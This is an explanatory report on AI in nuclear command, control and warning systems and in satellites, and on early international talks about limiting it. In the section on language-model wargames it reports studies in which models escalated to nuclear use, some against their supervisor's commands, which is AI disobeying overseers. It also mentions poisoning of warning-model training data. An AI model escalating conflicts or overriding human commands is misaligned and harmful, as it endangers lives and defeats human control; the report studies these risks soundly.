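# Early international talks on AI in nuclear and space security systems: the case, the forums and the obstacles

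## Which functions in nuclear and space security systems could be handed to machines?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have by far the most, and the others are China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each of the nine has a system for detecting an attack, deciding how to respond and sending orders to the crews who would fire the weapons. This system is usually called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and it includes people and procedures as well as sensors, computers and communication links. In the larger arsenals, much of it runs through satellites. Computers have done some of this work since the 1950s, and artificial intelligence (AI) could now do more of it. Diplomats, military officers and outside experts have begun to discuss which uses should be off limits, but they have agreed on few rules so far. Their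 talks are easy to misread because "AI in nuclear weapons" can mean anything from software that predicts when a radar part will fail to software that orders a launch. Most of the practical questions concern uses between those two.

Outsiders know the American system best. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems, and a cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls the system's governing requirement "always/never": a presidential launch order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists five functions, reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*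 (2024): detecting and characterising an attack, adapting nuclear plans, convening decision-makers, receiving and executing the President's orders, and directing the forces.

### From satellite to silo

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launched from the other side of the world can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes, and every step after launch has to happen within that time.

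The first sign of a launch is the heat of the rocket's plume, which satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect within minutes of lift-off. Software compares the data with preset thresholds, for instance for thermal signature or ballistic trajectory, and automatically generates an alert when the data exceed them, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. This is an older kind of automation, which Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, class as rule-based AI that passes its findings to human operators for validation. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data rather than from an engineer, might separate real launches from other heat sources faster. It is not public whether any such model runs on live American warning data.

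Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then pick up the missile in mid-flight. The United States wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles before it treats a warning as good, a practice called "dual phenomenology". Sunlight that fools an infrared sensor, for example, should not produce a radar echo. Algorithms do some of the sorting of radar data too. One American missile-defence radar, the AN/TPY-2, uses them to tell a warhead from the objects flying around it.

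The next step is assessment, in which a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment merges the feeds and characterises the threat. Software calculates each missile's path, likely impact point and time to target, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases. Human analysts verify the results, but they have so little time that they leave most of the arithmetic to the machine. The best public example of newer software for this step is Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. Pathfinder fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, and Mishra and Reiner count it as machine learning. Outsiders cannot say how much it would influence a judgement that a nuclear attack is under way.

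If the warning is judged credible, it goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where senior officials review it and bring in the President. Software already lays out options and their consequences for them. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to go further, recommending courses of action within moments and revising targets as new intelligence arrives. Because the details are secret, they say they inferred much of this from official priorities and hints, so it is better read as a forecast than as a description of equipment in use. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, did tell Congress in 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The equivalent policy document from 2018 did not mention AI.

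Only the President can make the decision, and no public source describes American software that makes it. Pre-programmed systems then compose the authenticated launch message, which travels by land line, undersea cable, airborne command post and satellite. Saltini and colleagues see a role for AI in routing messages through a network that an enemy is jamming or destroying, which people cannot do fast enough. It is unknown whether anyone has built such a system. Crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers receive the order and carry it out. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the President's decision.

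Russia's chain of command has similar steps, but the wait comes at a different point. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet procedure, which he thinks Russia largely kept. The early-warning system raises an alarm and grades it as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". The gravest alarms may go to the General Staff automatically, with human evaluation coming afterwards. A duty officer then sets up a conference call that probably includes the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from their portable terminals. This command connects the channels needed for a launch order, which the system physically cannot carry in peacetime. The leaders would then normally wait for positive confirmation, meaning nuclear explosions on their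 own territory, before deciding whether to fire.

That wait separates the Soviet arrangement from launch on warning, which allows a state to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough. Russian doctrine has mentioned the option explicitly since 2020, and a 2024 revision widened the trigger from ballistic missiles to a massive launch of "air and space attack means". Podvig suspects that the wording may serve to keep an attacker guessing, and doubts that the basic procedure has changed. The posture matters a great deal for any argument about AI, because a leader who fires on warning has only the sensors and the computers' analysis of their data, without the crude but reliable check on the software that waiting for explosions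 provides.

China has a simpler system with less Cold War hardware to replace, which makes it easier to install new technology quickly. India and Pakistan assign nuclear decisions to collective bodies and keep their command hubs close to the political centre. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that "NC3" in China refers mainly to software and applications for command, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure. If the Chinese and US governments both promised to keep AI out of NC3, their promises could therefore cover different systems.

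### Fixed rules, machine learning and delegation

Automating a function with fixed rules, using machine learning, and handing the launch decision to a machine are distinct, though public debate tends to conflate them. The Soviet system called Perimeter best illustrates the distinction.

Perimeter, in service since the mid-1980s, was designed in case a first strike killed the leadership and cut communications before anyone could order retaliation. Its core is a set of command missiles that carry transmitters instead of warheads. They would send the launch order to individual silos, bypassing every intermediate headquarters. This method of sending orders is not especially automatic. The United States also had a rocket for broadcasting launch orders, the Emergency Rocket Communications System of the 1960s.

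The preliminary command would authorise at least one reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions held, including confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. In the version known as the Dead Hand, the post would issue the order automatically once all the conditions were met, perhaps with no human involved. Soviet documents show that officials discussed such a mode in the 1980s and considered switching it on during a period of threat and telling the adversary so. But too few leaders supported the idea, and by Podvig's reading of those documents the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain would still have had to assess the situation. How much freedom the reserve post's crew has is unknown.

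In September 2026, several newspapers reported that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand. Podvig (2026) replied in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that Russia had never deactivated it. The evidence showed a significant upgrade of one command facility, at Kosvinsky Kamen, but no sign that the basic principles had changed.

The conditions attached to Perimeter are a checklist that requires no learning or AI in the modern sense. Engineers could have built a fully automatic launch system forty years ago, but leaders turned it down. Delegation is therefore a political choice that existed before modern AI, though better software may make it more tempting.

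Machine learning raises a different problem, because people cannot easily see why a trained neural network produces a given output, even if it always gives the same output for the same input. Planners have preferred rule-based systems in nuclear work because engineers can read a fixed rule, test it and say in advance what it will do with a given input. Even if humans still made every decision, a neural network used in a warning centre would affect what they believed.

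Accounts differ on how far AI has already entered nuclear systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. A few months earlier, a workshop of thirty specialists had concluded that AI was already in NC3 systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports the discussion, says that the American system used rule-based AI at several points, that the United States was probably exploring machine learning, and that the status of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, was unclear. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) treated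 integration as under way.

Part of this disagreement is over what counts as AI. If alert thresholds count, NC3 has used AI for decades, but if only trained models do, the evidence is limited to Pathfinder, statements of intent and informed guesses. Saltini and colleagues call it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, and point to the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear weapons laboratories. That is weak evidence, since those partnerships, as far as the companies have described them, involve research and risk evaluation in laboratories rather than work in warning centres. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still describes existing early-warning technology as semi-automated and locates the gains from AI in how systems process, verify and present information. Machine learning has most likely reached peripheral parts of the American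 system and is moving towards its core. The public record on Russia and China is too thin to support even that much confidence.

Functions at the edges of nuclear systems may matter more than they seem to. Shanahan worries more about AI in intelligence and conventional military systems, whose output reaches nuclear decision-makers without being labelled as AI-generated, than about a machine that can launch weapons. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on troop movements, and the summary might feed an assessment that reaches the President.

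This complicates "human control", the phrase on which most official statements rely. It refers to the principle that people, not machines, decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The common short form is "human in the loop", which means that a system cannot act until a person approves; a human "on the loop" only supervises and can step in. Su and colleagues find broad agreement on the principle but no definition of which actions it covers. The principle is easy to apply to launch authority. It is harder to apply to decision support, meaning software that filters information, assesses a situation or suggests options to a human who formally decides, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement. A president who responds to a warning that one program confirmed by choosing among three options that another program selected is in the loop, but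 may not be in control.

### What satellites do, and what they could do by themselves

The American nuclear command chain depends on satellites for its earliest warning of a launch and for one of its main routes for orders. Infrared satellites provide the warning, and other space-based sensors detect nuclear detonations. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which are hardened against attack, link the President and commanders with the forces.

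Most American NC3 systems, including AEHF, support both nuclear and conventional missions. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of crisis decision-making, lists convenience, lower costs and flexibility as the reasons. A satellite that detects ICBMs, for example, can also detect the shorter-range missiles used in a regional war. The drawback is what specialists call entanglement. An enemy who attacked such a satellite to win a conventional battle would also be attacking the other side's nuclear warning, and the victim would have to guess which of the two was the aim. American officials have said they would regard an attack on NC3 assets as highly escalatory.

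AI could also enter nuclear systems indirectly, through their entanglement with conventional ones. The Pentagon is building a network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to connect sensors and commanders across all its services, using AI to interpret the data. One of the project's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Software built for conventional war could therefore end up shaping nuclear warning without anyone separately deciding to allow it.

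Satellites can also act with less human help. An autonomous function is any task that a system carries out without a human acting at that moment, whether it follows fixed rules or uses machine learning. At least four such functions matter for security in orbit.

Collision avoidance is the most mature of the functions that could be handed to machines. SpaceX's Starlink satellites already steer around predicted collisions automatically, since a constellation of thousands is hard to fly by hand. The US military will face the same difficulty, because the Space Force plans to spread missile warning over many more satellites in lower orbits. Tracking is the next most mature function. Software already matches radar and telescope observations to known objects and predicts where they will go, and machine learning could flag a satellite that starts to behave oddly. An automatic manoeuvre or a mistaken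 flag could alarm the operator of a nearby satellite at a tense time, even though neither function resembles a weapon.

Rendezvous and proximity operations, in which one satellite manoeuvres close to another to service, inspect or possibly attack it, are more delicate. The final approach often needs onboard automation because signals take time and contact with the ground can lapse. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft, which flew its approach without control from the ground, misjudged its position and bumped into the satellite it was supposed to circle. The contact was gentle and both spacecraft were American, but a similar error near another country's early-warning satellite would be a serious diplomatic problem.

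Missile-defence targeting leaves the least time for human decisions. An ICBM's motors burn for only three to five minutes, so an orbital interceptor meant to hit the missile in that phase would have to receive a target and start moving almost at once. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile-defence programme, now called Golden Dome, that would include such interceptors. A human could set the rules beforehand or switch the system on in a crisis, but it is hard to see how a human could approve each shot.

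### What governments might talk about, and who does the talking

Governments judge all of these functions by their effect on strategic stability. Su and colleagues define strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). The same technology can both strengthen and weaken stability. Better sensors may reassure a leader who fears a surprise attack, but they may also help an attacker find the other side's hidden missiles.

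States that want to protect stability through talks can use dialogue, confidence-building measures or arms control. Dialogue requires the least of them. Officials might explain what they mean by human control and learn that the other side means something else, without either side having to change anything. A confidence-building measure requires a particular step, usually voluntary, that makes behaviour easier to read. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1988 to notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles, but neither agreement removed any weapons. Arms control restricts the development, testing, production, deployment or use of the weapons themselves. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish the two by purpose: confidence-building works through transparency and cooperation, and arms control through agreed limits and reductions. States that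 agree to limits usually want verification, a way to check that the others comply. New START, an arms control treaty that expired in February 2026, capped American and Russian strategic warheads.

People who object to "talks on AI and nuclear weapons" are often objecting to arms control, though those who call for such talks may want only a dialogue. A government can agree to explain how it tests its warning software without agreeing to limit it.

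Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials who speak for their governments, as in the P5 process, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States consult on nuclear matters. Track 2 brings together non-officials, such as academics and retired officers, who can suggest ideas that no ministry has cleared but cannot commit anyone to them. Track 1.5 includes both these experts and serving officials, who often attend in a personal capacity. Ideas that start in track 2 may take years to reach formal negotiations, and many never do.

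## How could AI in these systems make war more likely, and what is the evidence?

Most calls for talks start from the claim that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no machine controls a weapon. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* made that claim in 2018. AI could leave leaders less time to decide, give them false warnings, lead them to trust it too much, narrow the options they consider, or make them believe that an enemy can find their hidden weapons. Researchers have run experiments on trust in machines and on what language models recommend in a crisis. For the other mechanisms, the evidence is mostly a few near misses and reasoning about how the systems work.

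### Who gets the saved minutes?

Detecting, assessing and reporting a missile attack take up much of the half-hour or less before the warheads land, so faster software should leave more time for the decision. But some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner, which would speed up the whole conflict. If the enemy's software helps it find and strike targets faster, a leader also has less time before losing radars, bombers or command posts, however good the leader's own warning system is.

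The clearest evidence of a speed-up comes from conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to identify targets. With Maven, twenty people in one Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days.

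Nobody has shown that this pace has rushed a nuclear decision. The link is inferred from entanglement, because a faster conventional campaign gives a victim less time to work out why the enemy hit a satellite shared by nuclear and conventional forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) states without qualification that AI-enabled warfare will compress the time for human judgement. That is plausible for conventional battles. In a missile attack, flight time limits the total time available, and AI could leave either more or less of it for human judgement.

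### Why most alarms would be false

Warning systems look for an event that almost never happens, so even an excellent system can produce mostly false alarms. An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the probability of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over ten million days, there would be about ten attacks, and the system would catch nearly all of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about ten of the 1,010 alarms would be real, so an alarm would be right about 1% of the time. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

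P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

The table changes the assumptions to show which of them matter.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1% |
| The system detects 99.9% of attacks | 1% |
| False alarms occur on one day in 100,000 | 9% |
| Two fully independent sensors must both raise the alarm | 99% |
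| Two sensors, but 1% of one sensor's false alarms also trigger the other | 50% |
| One sensor, on a day when the chance of attack is one in 1,000 | 91% |

Detecting more attacks barely helps, and making false alarms ten times rarer helps only somewhat. Requiring a second independent sensor to confirm an alarm helps far more, because both sensors would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. However, the pair would miss about 2% of attacks, compared with 1% for a single sensor. This is why the United States checks satellite warnings against radar.

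The benefit depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. If even 1% of one sensor's false alarms also trigger the other, an alarm from both has no more than an even chance of being real. AI could cause such shared failures if one model merges the satellite and radar data before an officer sees either, or if two models learn the same mistake from the same training data. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) therefore asks whether the United States should adopt a "dual algorithm" rule, which would require two AI systems with different designs and training data to agree.

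The last row of the table is the most worrying. An alarm that a leader should almost certainly dismiss on a quiet day becomes credible when the leader already expects an attack. Intelligence summarised or interpreted by AI could contribute to that expectation, so an error in it would make a later false alarm more convincing. False alarms might also become more common in a crisis, when both sides are moving missiles and jamming each other's sensors.

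An adversary could also cause a false alarm deliberately, by feeding a sensor deceptive signals or by corrupting the data from which a model learns (data poisoning). *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) lists interference with command systems and disinformation aimed at decision-makers among the ways an adversary could use AI. A nuclear state would rarely want its enemy to believe that an attack was under way, but it might want to hide a real one, and a third party might want to start a war between two others. Deliberate deception is also more likely than an accident to fool two sensors at once.

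Testing cannot establish how well such a system would work, because engineers have no recordings of a large nuclear attack. They can count false alarms in peacetime and check whether satellites detect test launches, but they would have to train and test a model for such an attack mostly on simulations. The Federation of American Scientists workshop concluded that AI is riskiest in this kind of job, where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and humans have little chance to check the output.

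### What Petrov did in 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, suspected a malfunction because the number of missiles was too low for a real first strike and ground radars had not detected any. He correctly reported a false alarm. War on the Rocks cites the episode as evidence that people have an understanding of context that AI often lacks.

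If Petrov had reported an American attack, waking Soviet leaders with the news would have been very dangerous in one of the tensest years of the Cold War. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies, probably overstates the danger. It repeats the popular description of Petrov as "the man who saved the world" and sees "a very good chance" that a different report from him could have led to full-scale nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything, and if Podvig's reconstruction of Soviet procedure is right, the country's leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before deciding whether to fire.

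The episode shows that an automated system without machine learning can raise a convincing false alarm, and that a human can catch the error. It is weaker evidence that only a human could have caught it, because Petrov's two reasons, too few missiles and no radar confirmation, would be easy to write into software as rules. He added a willingness to doubt the system while the evidence was incomplete, since radars detect missiles later in flight than satellites do. One officer's good judgement on one night is also little evidence of how often others would do the same.

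### Would people catch the machine's mistakes?

Governments that promise human control are relying on operators to catch machine errors, as Petrov did. Operators of automated weapons have a mixed record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, though humans were in the loop both times. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

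*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

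Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Those who knew a little about AI were the most willing to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched in 20% of the rounds with AI advice, and that the rate peaked at 25% among people with more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. But only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so few were real experts. The main measure also counts good decisions along with bad ones, because someone who switched after correct advice was using the AI well.

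In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These figures understate how often participants followed wrong advice when they received it, because they also count trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

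Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials. Some of those participants may have been confident in their first answer, so the figure does not necessarily measure distrust of AI.

The researchers suggest that military education made the cadets less gullible, but they did not test this directly. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, although the adjusted estimates account for this. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

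Officers in a nuclear warning centre might do better or worse than the participants did. They train for the job, work in teams and know about past false alarms. But the participants met wrong advice often, while a good warning system might work correctly for years. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is almost always right. The experiments also tested only whether people accept a wrong answer, not whether they fail to act when the machine misses something. The results are a good argument for training, but 8% and 18% are not reliable estimates of how often a warning officer would believe a false alarm.

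### Options from a language model

Software can also influence a decision when the warning is correct. War on the Rocks gives the example of an algorithm that detects a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" might look for more information, but the label "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the data may not support. The Arms Control Association worries that commanders under pressure will then choose from an algorithm-written menu of responses that leaves out more creative solutions.

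Researchers cannot easily test this on the people who advise presidents, so several have tested language models instead. Fujimoto and Benz summarise two earlier studies. In one from 2024, all five models escalated in simulated conflicts, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. The other, from 2025, tested twelve newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands.

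The most striking results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither model could see the other's choice for that turn before making its own.

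At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents backed down after nuclear threats and strikes only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time to the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

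The rules of the game explain at least part of this. After each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated more, in proportion to the gap between their actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that made a concession would normally lose territory. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than capitulation, but the scoring rule is a simpler explanation. The games with deadlines have a similar problem, because a nuclear strike on the last turn could win the game and the simulation ended before the aftermath. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

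By contrast, a later and much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found that models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. The researchers gave eight models 151 short scenarios by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose restraint, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model chose a nuclear attack in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

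Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole difference. Part of it arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 27% of such games. In Payne's study, the three models' rates were between 64% and 86%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the study's design, in which models faced an opponent, a worsening crisis and a scoring rule that rewarded escalation.

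Inconsistency may be the more useful finding for anyone thinking of buying such a system, because advice that switches between nuclear and conventional threats on the same facts is not much use in a crisis. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when they advised North Korea (31% of the time) than when they advised the United States (10%). This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, and the study had no human experts for comparison.

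In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that such results have caused too much alarm. They reran part of the 2024 wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, and made two simple changes. Lowering the model's temperature (which controls how random its output is) from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Instructing the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

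They tested only one model, with ten runs for each change, but their result is a fair criticism of the other studies. Jensen and colleagues, for example, ran every model at a temperature of 1, which probably accounts for some of the inconsistency they found. But if fifty words of instruction can make a model much calmer, other instructions could presumably make it more aggressive. In Jensen and colleagues' study, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised one model's rate of nuclear threats and attacks by eight percentage points. A calmer answer is also not always a better one, and none of these studies measures whether a recommendation was wise.

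These games are very different from a real command system. No government is known to let a language model choose a nuclear response, and any advice a model drafted would pass through officers, lawyers and political leaders who have their own views. A military version of a model would also have different instructions, documents and tools, so it might behave differently from the public one. The games are good evidence that a model's advice can change with wording, deadlines and chance, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a nuclear war is.

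### Fear for hidden forces

Submarines and mobile missiles protect a state from a disarming first strike because an attacker cannot find all of them. AI might weaken this protection by searching satellite images, sonar recordings and other data faster than human analysts can. Lin lists the threat to the survival of nuclear forces as one of the main research questions about an adversary's AI.

If a state's leaders feared that an enemy could find their missiles, they might react even without proof. They might build more warheads, send the missiles out of their bases early in a crisis, or prepare to launch on warning. The enemy could read any of these steps as preparation for an attack.

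Finding all of a state's submarines at once is much harder than finding one. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and AI gives the enemy a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all ten at once is only about 35%. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, the enemy would need a 99% chance of finding each one. A single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. States with small forces are much more vulnerable. If a state has only one submarine on patrol, the enemy has a 90% chance of finding its whole force at sea. The calculation would also fail if a new kind of sensor exposed every submarine at once.

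AI can only analyse what sensors collect, and seawater blocks most signals. Mobile missiles can hide in tunnels or among decoys. Navies would keep secret whether AI has made submarines easier to find, and the public evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for any of the others. Fear that AI could expose hidden weapons could still affect policy, because military planners tend to assume the worst about what they cannot see. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop raised a similar concern that a state might escalate because it wrongly assumed its rival had connected automated launch to early warning.

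### The case that AI would make nuclear war less likely

Supporters of AI in nuclear systems can use several of these arguments in its favour. A model that is better than today's thresholds at telling a rocket plume from sunlight or a fire would raise fewer false alarms. In the illustrative example, a tenfold reduction in false alarms makes an alarm nine times as likely to be real. Software that watches bases, ports and communications might also detect preparations for an attack hours or days before a launch, which would help much more than saving a few minutes afterwards. War on the Rocks, which is critical of automated launch, accepts that well-designed AI could strengthen deterrence in this way.

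More resilient communications could do even more for stability. A leader who doubts that orders will get through after an attack has a reason to fire early. If AI can keep messages moving through a damaged or jammed network, leaders can be more confident of being able to retaliate and will be under less pressure to act on an unconfirmed warning. The Soviet Union apparently built Perimeter partly to guarantee retaliation, so that its leaders would not have to make a hasty decision on incomplete information. But Perimeter also created a new path to accidental war.

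AI might also catch some human mistakes. In the experiment with the cadets, participants rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice, so a little more trust in the machine would have improved their results. In a warning centre, the good advice might be that an apparent attack is a false alarm. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that AI could offset human biases by giving leaders a more balanced analysis. This argument is weaker when the stakes are so unequal, because wrongly confirming an attack once could be worse than giving many wrong answers about aircraft.

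Other uses carry little risk. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees gains in predictive maintenance and operational planning, though he thinks some of the dangers are inherent in machine learning. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts might escalate. Payne also thinks simulations could be a powerful tool for this, if researchers first check them against human behaviour. An analyst who uses a model to explore possible crises in peacetime has time to discard foolish results, unlike a president with ten minutes to decide. Even Peters thinks reducing the human role in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

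*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the summary of an academic roundtable, suggests that AI's effect on stability may shift as militaries learn more about the technology. Early systems may be the most dangerous because their operators do not yet know how they fail. It is reasonable to expect this danger to decrease with experience in logistics or intelligence work, where operators get regular feedback. Operators of nuclear warning systems get much less feedback because they see no real attacks and few serious false alarms.

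The benefits of AI in these systems are as uncertain as the dangers. Better sensors and communications would very likely help if engineers kept the sources of warning independent and people had time to check them. It is less certain that AI would give leaders more time. The Federation of American Scientists report points out that nobody has tested AI against other ways of gaining time, some of which may carry less risk. For instance, a state would gain more time by giving up launch on warning than by using any software.

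## Why talk before the systems are in place?

By the time people understand a technology well, they usually find it harder to change. The academic David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and Azure Forum's *Emerging AI governance for international security* applies it to AI. The effects of AI on nuclear systems are still uncertain, so governments could reasonably decide to wait. In ten years they might know which uses had failed and could limit only those, but doing so would probably be harder by then.

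Advocates give four main reasons for starting talks early. Governments defend a system more stubbornly once they have paid for it, written doctrine around it and hired contractors to maintain it. Negotiators may need years to agree on definitions. A communication channel helps in a crisis only if it already exists. Separate talks on nuclear weapons, satellites and military AI could miss dangers that involve more than one of them. Cold War negotiators faced versions of all four problems, and their experience supports some of these arguments much better than others.

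### Limits before and after deployment

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a weapon can be easier to ban when no military yet relies on it for its defence. Their examples include the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or station them on the Moon. Negotiators knew much about the danger because an American nuclear test in space in 1962 had damaged several satellites. Both superpowers could have put a bomb in orbit, but neither had much reason to, since a missile on the ground was cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. Neither had a lead worth protecting, and both had said in 1963 that they would not put nuclear weapons in orbit. Even so, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), President Johnson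 had to push the treaty through against resistance from the American military.

The treaty also left a gap. Neither superpower had badly wanted the weapon it gave up, and the Soviet Union was still testing a similar one, a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit of the Earth. The American defence secretary said in November 1967 that this did not violate the treaty.

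The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has a similar history. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so the technology was familiar and its effect on eyes was well known. A few countries had also developed lasers as blinding weapons. In 1995 a Chinese company was marketing a portable one, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted one. But no army depended on such weapons, and many people found them repugnant. Negotiators banned lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power, so they didn't have to predict how lasers would develop, and armies could keep their rangefinders. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success so far.

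Both cases show that early limits can hold, but they are a biased sample, because governments gave up things they did not much want. The closest equivalent to these in nuclear command is a machine that can launch weapons without human approval, which Soviet leaders turned down in the 1980s. Militaries have much stronger reasons to want better warning and decision support, so a better comparison for those uses is a weapon that one side was eager to have.

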